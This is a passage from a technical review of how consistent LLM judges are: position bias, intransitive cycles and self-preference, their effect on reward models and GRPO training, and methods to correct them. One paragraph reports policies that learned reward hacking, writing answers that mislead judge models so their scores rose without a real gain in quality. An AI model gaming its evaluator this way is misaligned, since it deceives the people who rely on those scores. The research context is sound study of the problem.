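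The correlation of 0.90 for far pairs also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers used human scores to decide which pairs were far apart. The measure therefore already contains information about agreement with people. A judge that barely distinguishes two texts that people rank far apart is likely to flip its verdict on them, and its ranking will also differ from the human one. The measure is useful for diagnosis, but unlike SAGE, it requires human ratings or some substitute for them.

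Brocai and Becker acknowledge that with 12 data points the test has little power to detect moderate correlations, and that results from educational texts may not apply to leaderboards. They chose judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters and two small OpenAI models because larger models score close to the maximum on these texts.

### Consistency within a run and between runs

Consistency is also more than one property. Pokharel and colleagues distinguish between the absence of cycles within one run and agreement between the rankings from two runs. They describe a method that picks a random ranking on each run and answers every comparison from it. This method never produces a cycle, but its rankings change from run to run. At the other extreme, a method that always gives the same cyclic verdicts always leads to the same ranking, although no ranking fits all of its verdicts.

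In their simulations with a Bradley–Terry judge, the two properties usually rose together, and fewer cycles meant a more accurate ranking. But they were not interchangeable: at a coefficient of consistency of 0.5, the Kendall correlation between two runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100, because each item in the larger set is compared more often.

The real cases formed four datasets, three on housing and one on emergency patients, and each run compared a random 40% of the pairs. On all four datasets, Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles of the three models and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest agreement between runs. The table shows three of the datasets.

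| Dataset | Llama, consistency within a run | Llama, agreement between runs | Qwen, consistency within a run | Qwen, agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people needing housing | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| Families needing housing | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Only the result for families shows a clear trade-off. In the other two rows, Qwen's lead in agreement between runs is 0.002, too small to mean much. The results do show that a judge with noticeably more cycles can produce equally stable rankings.

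Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring cycles on a small complete set first. If there are few cycles but the rankings still change between runs, the remedy is to collect more comparisons, but this won't make the verdicts transitive if there are many cycles. Neither the number of cycles nor the change in rankings between runs shows whether the rankings match the right order, and the researchers note that their tests can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

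A judge can also be consistent in one format and not in another. Feng and colleagues checked how often the answer that scored higher when the two were scored separately also won the direct comparison. On the hard sets, it did so in 32.5% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, although Gemini's verdicts were far more stable when the order of the answers was swapped. Equal scores may account for part of the difference.

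### Wrong verdicts and wrong rankings

SAGE and the study of school texts measure different kinds of accuracy. An error rate counts wrong verdicts, and when one answer is better, a judge that picks a different winner in each order is wrong in one of them. A ranking combines many verdicts, so random errors partly cancel. The same judge can therefore have a high error rate and still rank texts well.

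The pairs differ too. LLMBar and RewardBench 2 set correct answers against incorrect ones, so many of their pairs differ widely in correctness. Brocai and Becker expect their objection to matter less for such pairs, because fewer close pairs distort the average. This could explain why overall consistency did well in SAGE, but no study has yet tested the same judges on both kinds of task with both measures of accuracy.

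This suggests that a judge should at least give stable verdicts on clearly different answers. For a rough ranking, stability on those answers matters more than stability on close pairs. Close pairs will matter more, as Brocai and Becker say, for a leaderboard of nearly equal models, because the disputed places there depend on small differences.

Two models of nearly equal ability can give very different answers to the same prompt, one right and the other wrong. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 51% of prompts and model B on 49%. One judge picks the wrong winner at random 20% of the time. Another makes no random errors but always favours B on a particular 2% of prompts where A's answer is better.

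| Judge | Flip rate | A's win rate | Model ranked first, given enough prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 51.0% | A |
| Random errors | 32% | 50.6% | A |
| Small consistent bias | 0% | 49.0% | B |

Because of its random errors, the noisy judge needs about 28,000 prompts to put A ahead by two standard errors, while a perfect judge needs about 10,000. On a benchmark of 805 prompts like AlpacaEval, either of these judges could easily rank the two models wrongly. More prompts would eventually correct the noisy judge's ranking, but not the biased judge's.

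## How inconsistent verdicts become training rewards

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train a model as well as to rank it. The model being trained is called the policy. Its reward can come from a reward model fitted to verdicts collected beforehand, or from the judge comparing the policy's answers during training.

### A reward model fitted to the verdicts

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took the first route, with Google's PaLM 2 models as judges:

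1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then read off its probabilities for the replies "1" and "2".
2. The researchers average the results from both presentation orders. The label for the pair might be 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other.
3. The researchers fit a reward model whose scores bring the Bradley–Terry probability for each pair as close as possible to its label.
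4. The policy writes new answers and learns from the reward model's scores.

Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. For a policy trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they favored neither.

Lee and colleagues found position bias in their judges, especially the smaller ones. Yet when they used a judge no larger than the policy, raters preferred the trained policy's summaries 68% of the time. An AI-feedback reward can therefore improve a model even when the judge is biased, although these results don't show how much better an unbiased judge would have done. The 2026 audit of 21 judges found that newer judges flip less often on ordinary pairs.

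Intransitivity causes a different problem because a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each label gives the winner a 0.9 probability of being preferred. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair, so the reward model loses all three strong preferences. If the wins differ in strength, the scores follow the average win rates, as on a leaderboard.

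Developers may never notice such a cycle. In the datasets that Lee and colleagues used, each example contains a single pair of answers, so a contradiction appears only as opposite labels for similar answers in different examples. The reward model learns a compromise between the labels.

The compromise also depends on which answers are in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward model's scores depend on the policy that wrote the training answers, much as adding copies of a model can change a leaderboard's order. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

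Position bias affects the reward model through its training labels. Averaging over both orders shrinks the score gaps, and showing each pair once in random order adds noise. A fixed order is worse if each answer's position depends on which model wrote it. For example, if a new model's answers always come second and the judge favours the second position, the reward model can learn to score the new model's style highly. Self-preference could have the same effect if the pairs mix answers from the judge's model family with answers from other families.

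### Rewards from comparisons within a group

The second route often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The judge compares them in pairs.
3. Each answer's reward is its win rate against the rest of the group.
4. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

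*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this reward and notes that the number of judgments grows with the square of the group size. A group of eight answers needs 56 judgments if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

Other methods need fewer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes one that picks a single answer as the pivot and compares the others only with it, in both orders, which takes 14 judgments for eight answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) runs a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after two losses. Among K answers, the one that finishes in place ρ gets this reward:

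r = 1 − (ρ − 1) / (K − 1)

The winner gets 1 and the last answer gets 0.

The choice of method matters when the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer wins once, so all three have the same win rate and an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The other methods produce a signal, but it depends on arbitrary choices.

| Reward method | A | B | C |
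|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comparison with a pivot, A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison with a pivot, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Double elimination, A and B meet first | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Double elimination, B and C meet first | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the tournament, the answer that sits out the first match always wins.

A cycle inside a larger group removes only part of the training signal. If four answers can be ranked consistently, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the best answer beats the other three but those three form a cycle, the advantages are 1.73 for the best and −0.58 for each of the others. The policy still learns to favour the best answer, but not how to order the rest.

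Position bias can instead create differences in reward between equally good answers. Suppose four answers are equally good and the judge always picks the one it sees first. If the judge sees each pair once, in random order, either answer is equally likely to win. The six pairs produce six wins, which can't be divided equally among four answers, so some answers always get a positive advantage and others a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes these advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, every pair is a tie and all the advantages are zero.

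A judge can also compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. If the reference always appears in the same place, position bias shifts every reward in the same direction. Suppose three answers differ from the reference by −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 points, and the judge has a position bias b of 1 in favour of the policy's answers. The bias raises their win probabilities from 0.18, 0.38 and 0.62 to 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82. Subtracting the group's mean removes most of this shift. But if the reward counts only wins and losses, a judge without noise gives the second and third answers the same reward, even though the second is worse than the reference and the third is better. With a bias as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's on news summaries, all three answers would win and receive equal rewards, so the group would provide no training signal.

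These problems are likely to be common because the answers in a group come from the same policy and are often close in quality. Feng and colleagues designed the hard sets in SAGE to resemble such groups, and they report about 200% more inconsistency on these sets than on the easy ones. Across their 13 judges, the average flip rate rises from about 15% to 41%. The relative increase ranges from 66% for Claude 3 Haiku to 247% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

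Feng and colleagues conclude that judge models may be unsuitable for reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy. When a judge picks the worse of two nearly equal answers, the mistake does little harm by itself. It matters more in GRPO, where a group of nearly equal answers can produce advantages as large as those from a group of good and bad answers.

### Removing cycles before training

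Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, treat cycles as random errors and remove them before computing the rewards. They first measured how often cycles occur on RewardBench 2 questions with four answers each. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle on 5.0% of questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on 8.2%, although another passage in the paper gives 6.7% as the highest rate. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle on 62.5% of these questions.

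If ties are ignored, each of these cyclic groups contains one or two cyclic triads out of four. The rates therefore correspond to about 1% to 4% of triads, similar to the strict-cycle rates in other studies. Each question has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so these groups differ from groups of answers written by a single policy, where cycles may be more common.

The method has four steps:

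1. The judge compares every pair of answers. The program records the wins as arrows, as in the repair of leaderboard cycles, and leaves out ties.
2. A fast approximate procedure turns the arrows into a ranking. It puts answers with no losses at the front and answers with no wins at the back. When neither kind remains, it takes the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses and places it next at the front.
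3. The program removes every arrow that contradicts the ranking.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which GRPO then normalises as usual.

Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, D and the judge's only mistake is to pick D over A. A and B then have two wins each, so a reward based on win rates treats them as equal. Removing D's win over A gives rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the right order. But A and B also start with the same surplus of wins over losses, so the method removes that win only if its tie-break puts A first. If the tie-break puts B first, the method removes A's correct win over B. In a plain cycle of three answers, the tie-break decides the whole ranking, so the method produces an arbitrary training signal where win rates would give none.

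Liu and colleagues justify the removals with a noise model in which there is one true ranking and each verdict independently matches it with the same probability p, above one half. Under this model, a wrong verdict on two answers far apart in the ranking can appear in many cycles, because each answer ranked between them can complete one. They estimate that such an error appears in about p / (1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct verdict, or four times as many if p is 0.8.

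They tested this in simulations with 8 to 12 answers. Errors made up 85.2% of the removed verdicts, compared with 20.1% of all verdicts. With eight answers, 76.3% of the removed verdicts were errors, so about one in four was correct. The simulated errors followed the same noise model, so the test doesn't show whether real judges make errors of this kind.

Real errors are probably harder to find, because judges make many of their mistakes on answers that rank next to each other. Under the noise model, a wrong verdict on such a pair appears, on average, in as many cycles as a correct one, because no answer lies between the two. Like other methods of repairing cycles, this one also misses consistent biases.

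Liu and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. GPT-4.1 graded the trained models by win rate on Arena-Hard and by a score out of ten on the first turn of MT-Bench. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B model | Arena-Hard, 8B model | MT-Bench, 14B model | MT-Bench, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 | 49.2 | 7.31 | 6.58 |
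| Separate score for each answer | 48.4 | 50.2 | 7.93 | 7.32 |
| Win rate, cycles kept | 51.6 | 51.9 | 7.58 | 6.89 |
| Cycles removed | 52.9 | 52.5 | 8.06 | 7.46 |

Removing cycles gave higher scores than using win rates in all four columns. The gains on Arena-Hard, 1.3 and 0.6 points, are too small to rule out chance, because single runs with the same reward typically varied by about a point. The gains on MT-Bench are clearer, but scoring responses separately, which can't produce cycles, also beat win rates there, so something other than cycles may explain why win rates did worse.

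Another result suggests that chance affects Arena-Hard scores. Liu and colleagues also tested HodgeRank, which fits scores to the verdicts by least squares. If every pair has a winner, these scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so after normalisation they give the same rewards as win rates. Yet the HodgeRank policy scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained on win rates scored 51.6. Only chance or the handling of ties can explain this gap, which is more than half the gain from removing cycles.

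Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some intransitive preferences may be real, for instance when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. In such cases, their method would remove valid preferences. They suggest using several judges, or looking for cycles that recur across prompts, to distinguish real intransitive preferences from judging errors.

### Modelling cycles

If some cycles are real, a reward needs more than one number per answer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes the general preference model, which gives each answer one or more pairs of numbers, x and y. With a single pair, the log-odds that answer i beats answer j follow the same formula as in the CloseSort ranking method:

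s(i,j) = x(i) · y(j) − y(i) · x(j)

With more pairs of numbers, the model adds up one such term per pair. The paper proves that with as many pairs as there are answers, the model can reproduce any set of log-odds, including cycles, if s(i,j) = −s(j,i).

If the numbers are scaled so that x² + y² = 1, each answer lies on a circle, and its log-odds of beating another answer equal the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. The model places each answer once, so it can score a large group without judging every pair separately. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this model to reinforcement learning.

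The circle has a limitation, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. An answer beats only those on the half of the circle behind it. Three answers in a cycle never fit into one half, so no fourth answer can beat all three, even if it is clearly the best. More pairs of numbers help, but for any fixed number of pairs, some larger cycle causes the same problem. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score r to the cyclic part c:

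s(i,j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i,j)

An answer with a high enough r can beat every member of a cycle. In tests on artificial data with a cycle of three answers and a fourth, better answer, this hybrid model learned faster and more accurately than the general preference model.

The next table shows its accuracy on RewardBench 2, using the better of two sizes for the general and hybrid models.

| Reward model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
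|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid model | 57.6% | 71.0% |

These gains are weak evidence that real preferences are cyclic. Most of the benchmark's labels separate right answers from wrong ones and so contain no cycles, and the gains may come from the flexibility that the extra numbers give the model. Huang and colleagues emphasise the improvement on questions with several equally good answers, but the percentages for those questions are consistent with a set of 102, so the gain over Bradley–Terry would be two questions for Gemma and one for Llama.

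The gains were larger when the reward models were used to train a policy. In Arena-Hard comparisons judged by GPT models, with Gemma-2B as the base model, the policy trained on hybrid rewards won 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for the policy trained with the general preference model and 40.9% for the one trained with Bradley–Terry.

The cyclic part may have contributed little to this result. In round t of training, Huang and colleagues multiplied the ordinary part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore had a weight of zero in the first round and only 0.42 in the third and final round. When both parts had full weight throughout, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 1.75 points lower. The full-weight version still did better than both older reward models, but that could be because its ordinary scores were more accurate.

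### Training towards an equilibrium

A reward model that represents cycles raises a further question, because there may be no best answer for the policy to learn. Munos and colleagues replace the search for the highest-scoring answer with a game between two policies. They look for the policy π* whose lowest win rate against any rival policy π′ is as high as possible:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

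This policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time. If the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A by equal margins, the policy produces each answer a third of the time. Nash averaging on leaderboards uses the same idea.

Munos and colleagues use three groups of people to show how an equilibrium policy differs from one that maximises an ordinary reward. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and the third prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group is 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, a Bradley–Terry reward is slightly higher for answer 1 than for the others, so the reward-maximising policy always writes answer 1. The equilibrium policy writes answers 1 and 2 each 34.3% of the time and answer 3 31.3% of the time. If the first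 group became slightly larger than the others, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to answer 2, while the equilibrium policy would barely change.

The example exaggerates the practical difference. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point, so a tiny difference in reward would have little effect. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalty also guarantees a single equilibrium in the equilibrium approach.

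In Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, the current policy generates one answer and a mixture of the current and starting policies generates another. The reward is the probability that the first answer beats the second. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of policy, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium.

Without such a safeguard, a cycle in the judge's preferences can keep the policy switching between answers. Suppose the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the policy writes A 80% of the time and the others 10% each. If each answer is compared with the policy's own answers, and an identical answer counts as half a win, A wins 50% of the time, B 15% and C 85%. Training therefore makes C more common. Once C dominates, B has the highest win rate, and once B dominates, A does again.

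If A, B and C form a genuine cycle and the policy already writes them equally often, an advantage of zero is correct, because favouring any one of them would make the policy easier to beat. If the cycle comes from noise, an advantage of zero means that training misses a real difference in quality. Removing a noisy cycle helps on average if the method usually deletes the mistaken verdict, but removing a genuine cycle rewards one answer over the others for no reason.

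The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on why a judge forms cycles, and the evidence on that is mixed. Munos and colleagues were considering populations of people, where different groups can disagree consistently. A single judge model may form cycles because of position bias or noise, and an equilibrium would then preserve its errors as if they were preferences. Nash learning and the general preference model also assume that verdicts don't depend on presentation order, so the verdicts from both orders have to be averaged first.

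### Self-preference and harm to trained models

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list self-preference and position bias among the weaknesses of AI feedback. The studies they cite as evidence tested judges but did not train policies on the verdicts.

Self-preference can cancel out in training when a model compares its own answers with one another and favours them all equally. It affects the rewards when the model favours some of those answers more than others. For example, a judge that favours familiar text could gradually make the policy's writing more uniform by rewarding its most typical answers. The evidence on familiarity suggests this would happen, but none of the training experiments described here isolates the effect.

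*RLAIF vs. RLHF* shows that self-judging can work. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used the same version of PaLM 2 as both the judge and the starting policy. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing pairs. Human raters preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that a small Gemma model became more decisive but also more pliable in three training runs in which it judged pairs of its own arguments about moral dilemmas. The paper suggests that self-preference may have played a part, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of rewarding arguments in general, because no run used a fixed outside judge.

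*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) shows more directly that faulty rewards harm training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems and controlled the amount and type of error in the reward. More error slowed learning and lowered the best performance, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same level of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. A judge also rewards a wrong answer when it favours its own incorrect one, but in this test the researchers introduced the errors themselves.

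Other experiments show that policies learn to exploit judge models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, policies trained with a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, meaning that their reward rose without a matching improvement in quality. A Llama policy with eight billion parameters, trained with a reasoning judge, scored as high as 90.8 on Arena-Hard, but it did so by learning to write answers that mislead judge models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar problem in models trained against a judge that had no correct answer for comparison. These studies show harm from judges that a policy can fool, but they don't attribute it to position bias, intransitivity or self-preference.

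The best direct evidence on cycles is the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which any harm was small. A direct test of position bias would be to train one policy with order swapping and another without. A direct test of self-preference would be to compare a policy's own verdicts with those of an equally accurate judge from another family.

Such tests are rare partly because they take a lot of compute. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) says that the strongest test of a judge would be to train a separate policy with it, but that this requires several full training runs. The paper instead used a knockout tournament in which each judge picked the best of eight answers. The tournament shows which answers the judge would reward, but the effect on a trained policy is still an inference.

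## What has been tried to make judges consistent

Researchers have tried to make judges more consistent by changing the prompt, using more of the information in each reply, correcting the verdicts afterwards and retraining the judge. Many of these methods need extra calls to the judge, which are counted below relative to a baseline of one call per pair.

### Order swapping

Showing each pair in a random order takes one call per pair, while judging each pair in both orders takes at least two. Xu and colleagues called the judge twice in each order, so comparing 20 models on 805 prompts took about 612,000 calls, compared with 153,000 at one call per pair.

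GPT-4-Turbo produced 17% to 44% fewer intransitive cases than with a random order, although GPT-3.5-Turbo produced slightly more. GPT-4-Turbo's reduction was smallest for the three models of nearly equal quality, where consistent verdicts are hardest to get.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct biases that are the same in both orders, such as self-preference or favoring long answers. It also creates ties, which can hide useful information.

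### What a tie throws away

Under the strict rule, a pair is a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on a share r of pairs and ends up with a tie on a share f. If a tie counts as half a correct verdict, the judge's accuracy is r + f/2. A method that breaks the ties and picks the better answer with probability q has an accuracy of r + qf, so it gains:

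f × (q − ½)

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured this gain on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, each with a preferred answer. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote a short explanation and could declare a tie. One method read a verdict from each order and then combined the verdicts. The other combined the probabilities from the two orders and then read a single verdict. Using the same two calls, the first method was right 56.7% of the time and the second 73.1%. On MT-Bench, their accuracies were 57.5% and 78.1%.

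The gain on RewardBench means that f × (q − ½) is about 0.164. Since q can't exceed 1, the first method must have declared a tie on at least about a third of the pairs. If it declared a tie on half of them, the probabilities favored the better answer in 83% of those ties. So a judge that changes its verdict often still prefers one answer overall, and its probabilities from each run show which one.

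The gain is much smaller for a judge that rarely changes its verdict. When GPT-4o chose a winner without writing out its reasoning, combining the probabilities first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 89.7% to 90.5%.

Breaking every tie also makes the results overconfident. The study measured this with mean squared error, the average squared gap between the method's preference and the correct label. Always declaring a tie would give an error of 0.25. When the second method forced a winner, Llama's error rose from 0.240 to 0.265, even though its accuracy was much higher. Keeping the averaged preference as a number gave about the same accuracy with an error of 0.207 to 0.222. Rankings and training rewards can use this number directly, so a verdict is often unnecessary.

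### Changing the instructions

Xu and colleagues tried six versions of the judge's prompt on three models of nearly equal quality. In the table, a pair is stable if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. The last two columns show how many of the 805 prompts had intransitive verdicts.

| Instructions to GPT-4-Turbo | Stable pairs | Intransitive, with tie band | Intransitive, without tie band |
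|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a winner | 60% | 68 | 23 |
| Use a checklist | 59% | 64 | 23 |
| Reason first | 71% | 153 | 47 |
| Reason first, with a checklist | 68% | 177 | 52 |
| Reason first, ties allowed | 61% | 144 | 92 |
| Reason first, with a checklist, ties allowed | 58% | 193 | 139 |

The checklists require one extra call per prompt. They made little difference on their own and made the results slightly worse when combined with written reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that once the judge starts to reason, its own criteria may conflict with the checklist.

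Having the judge write out its reasoning requires no extra calls but makes each reply longer. It probably adds intransitive cases by making the judge more certain, so opposite verdicts in the two orders cancel almost exactly. The *Judgment Distribution* study measured the spread of the judge's probability over the possible verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it.

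Greater certainty may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Xu and colleagues found less position bias with reasoning, while the *Judgment Distribution* study found more cases of severe position bias. Xu and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when the answers were swapped, while the *Judgment Distribution* study also considered how far the judgments shifted. Reasoning could make these changes both rarer and larger.

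Whether reasoning improves accuracy depends on the judge. When the probabilities were combined before the verdict, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 90.5% to 88.6% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.6% to 74.2%.

Feng and colleagues tested a different kind of reasoning, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning slightly improved both of SAGE's consistency scores. This is compatible with the rise in intransitive cases that Xu and colleagues found. Flips make up nearly all of SAGE's second score, so if reasoning reduces flips, that score improves even if contradictions between different pairs become more common.

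Letting the judge declare a tie when two answers are close has produced poor results. Xu and colleagues conclude that it increases both position bias and intransitivity, but their counts only partly support this. Among the prompts with reasoning and no checklist, when ties were allowed, intransitive cases rose from 47 to 92 without the tie band but fell from 153 to 144 with it. The drop in stable pairs may also come partly from the definition of a stable pair, which requires the preference to stay above or below one half. A judge that calls two answers equal in both orders is consistent but may not meet this definition.

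Allowing ties didn't help accuracy either. Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning and combined probabilities, was right on 74.2% of RewardBench pairs when it had to choose a winner, 73.2% when it could also declare a tie, and 70.0% when it had five options from much better to much worse.

Of all the changes to the instructions, having the judge write its own rubric most clearly improved consistency. In SAGE, a fixed rubric for each question reduced pair instability by 16.1% and the number of changes needed to reach a ranking by 11.0%. This requires one extra call per question, which adds about 3% when six answers need 30 judgments, but 50% when a single pair is judged in both orders. Most of the inconsistency remains. The 13 judges in SAGE changed their verdicts on about 41% of hard pairs on average, and a 16.1% reduction would lower this to 34%.

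### Reading more from each reply

Scores for single answers lose information in the same way as verdicts on pairs. If a judge marks answers from 1 to 9 and the program keeps only the most probable mark, many answers get the same mark. The alternative is to average the possible marks, weighting each by its probability:

mean score = Σ s × P(s)

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* scores each answer by the mean of the judge's probability distribution over marks instead of the most probable mark. On RewardBench, without written reasoning, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties. The most probable marks were equal on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the mean picked the better answer on 72% and 69% of those pairs. If a tie counts as half correct, breaking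 these ties adds 3.7 and 6.7 points, close to the observed gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

TrustJudge, the method proposed by Wang and colleagues, uses this idea in two components. The first applies to single scores. The judge marks an answer on a finer scale than the final one, for example out of 100 instead of 5. The program normalises the probabilities of the valid marks so that they add up to one, takes their mean and scales the result back:

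S = (Σ s × P(s)) × (range of the final scale) / (range of the fine scale)

The second component applies to pairs, which the judge sees in both orders. For each outcome (A wins, B wins or a tie), the program adds the probabilities from the two orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total. In the following example, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| Order | A wins | Tie | B wins |
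|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| B first | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Ordinary order swapping would record a tie, but TrustJudge picks A. A second version adopts the verdict from whichever order gives the text the lower perplexity. Neither version takes more calls than ordinary swapping, but both need token-level data that some providers don't release.

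With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of answer sets with a transitivity violation fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. The share of pairs where separate scores and direct comparisons conflicted fell from 23.32% to 14.89%, counting pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a winner.

Some of this improvement would occur even if the method added no information. If a judge decides by coin flip, 94% of sets of four answers contain a violation after order swapping. Breaking every tie with another coin flip lowers this to 62.5%. The verdicts are still just as random, but no ties remain that could contradict the wins.

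Wang and colleagues also report that exact matches with the correct verdicts rose by 1.19 to 6.85 points across model sizes. This measure has the same weakness, because it counts a tie as wrong whenever one answer is better. Breaking such ties by coin flip would turn half of them into matches. The theoretical argument for the perplexity version is also inconclusive, because it proves only that the rule makes decisions less uncertain. The RewardBench results are stronger evidence for adding up probabilities, because they count a tie as half correct and so don't reward random tie-breaking.

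The studies reach different conclusions about finer scales. Wang and colleagues recommend finer scales because they preserve small differences. On RewardBench, moving from 9 to 99 possible marks lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's mean scores from 88.0% to 86.7% and left Llama-3.1-8B's at 79.3%. A finer scale seems to add little once the program uses the mean.

### Estimating the order effect

A program can also remove position bias when it computes the ranking, by estimating the position term b that Cai and colleagues add to the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, DIAL, works even if few pairs are also shown in reverse order, so it needs little more than one call per pair.

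They tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another collection of compared answers. They used five judges that were sensitive to order, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2. In one condition, the two orders were balanced. In another, only 5% of comparisons appeared in the reverse order. In the last, they also added eight artificial judges that voted purely by position.

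A simple fit that pooled all the verdicts and ignored order predicted the human votes much worse when the orders were unbalanced, and worse still when the artificial judges were added. Those judges also harmed a version of DIAL without the position term. With the position term, DIAL stayed stable in all three conditions, so it suits large collections of existing verdicts where nobody balanced the order.

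Removing the order effect doesn't make a judge agree with people, so DIAL has a second stage that uses a small number of human votes. It first finds μ, the pattern of scores that the judges have in common. In its simplest form, it then assumes that the human scores follow the same pattern on a different scale:

human scores = c × μ

The human votes are needed only to fit the number c, rather than a separate score for every model. If the assumption holds, this greatly reduces the error. With N models and n human votes, fitting separate scores adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to the expected prediction loss, while fitting c adds about 1/(2n). For 20 models and 800 votes, the added losses are about 0.012 and 0.0006.

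However, multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the human votes in this version can stretch or shrink the gaps between models but can't correct a ranking that the judges share. If all the judges favour long answers, the final ranking does too. The mismatch between μ and the true human scores also stays the same as votes accumulate, so with enough votes it exceeds the error from fitting separate scores.

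Cai and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive version, which fits human and judge verdicts together:

total loss = human loss + λ × judge loss

A small λ lets the human votes change the shared pattern. The program chooses λ by estimating how well each value predicts human votes left out of the fit. On Chatbot Arena, with 2,000 judge verdicts, the simple version's agreement with people barely improved as more human votes were added, while the adaptive version's agreement kept improving.

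DIAL corrects scores rather than single verdicts, and it assumes that a judge's position bias is the same on every pair in the fit. Claude Haiku's bias differed about tenfold between two datasets, so an estimate of b from one task is not safe to use on another.

### Recalibrating with human labels

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as misplaced confidence in a group of pairs. For example, a judge with a length bias is too confident in the first answer when that answer is the longer one. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's confidence in that answer. The bias for a group is the largest gap between the two averages in any band of confidence:

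bias = max over bands of | average of (Y − f) |

The method, CaLLM, works in four steps:

1. The judge sees each pair once and states its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. A language model converts both answers into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the program summarises the difference between them.
3. An algorithm uses pairs with human labels to find groups where the judge's confidence is too high or too low. It needs no list of suspected biases, although a developer can supply one.
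4. The program adjusts the confidence for each group it finds and applies the same adjustments to new pairs.

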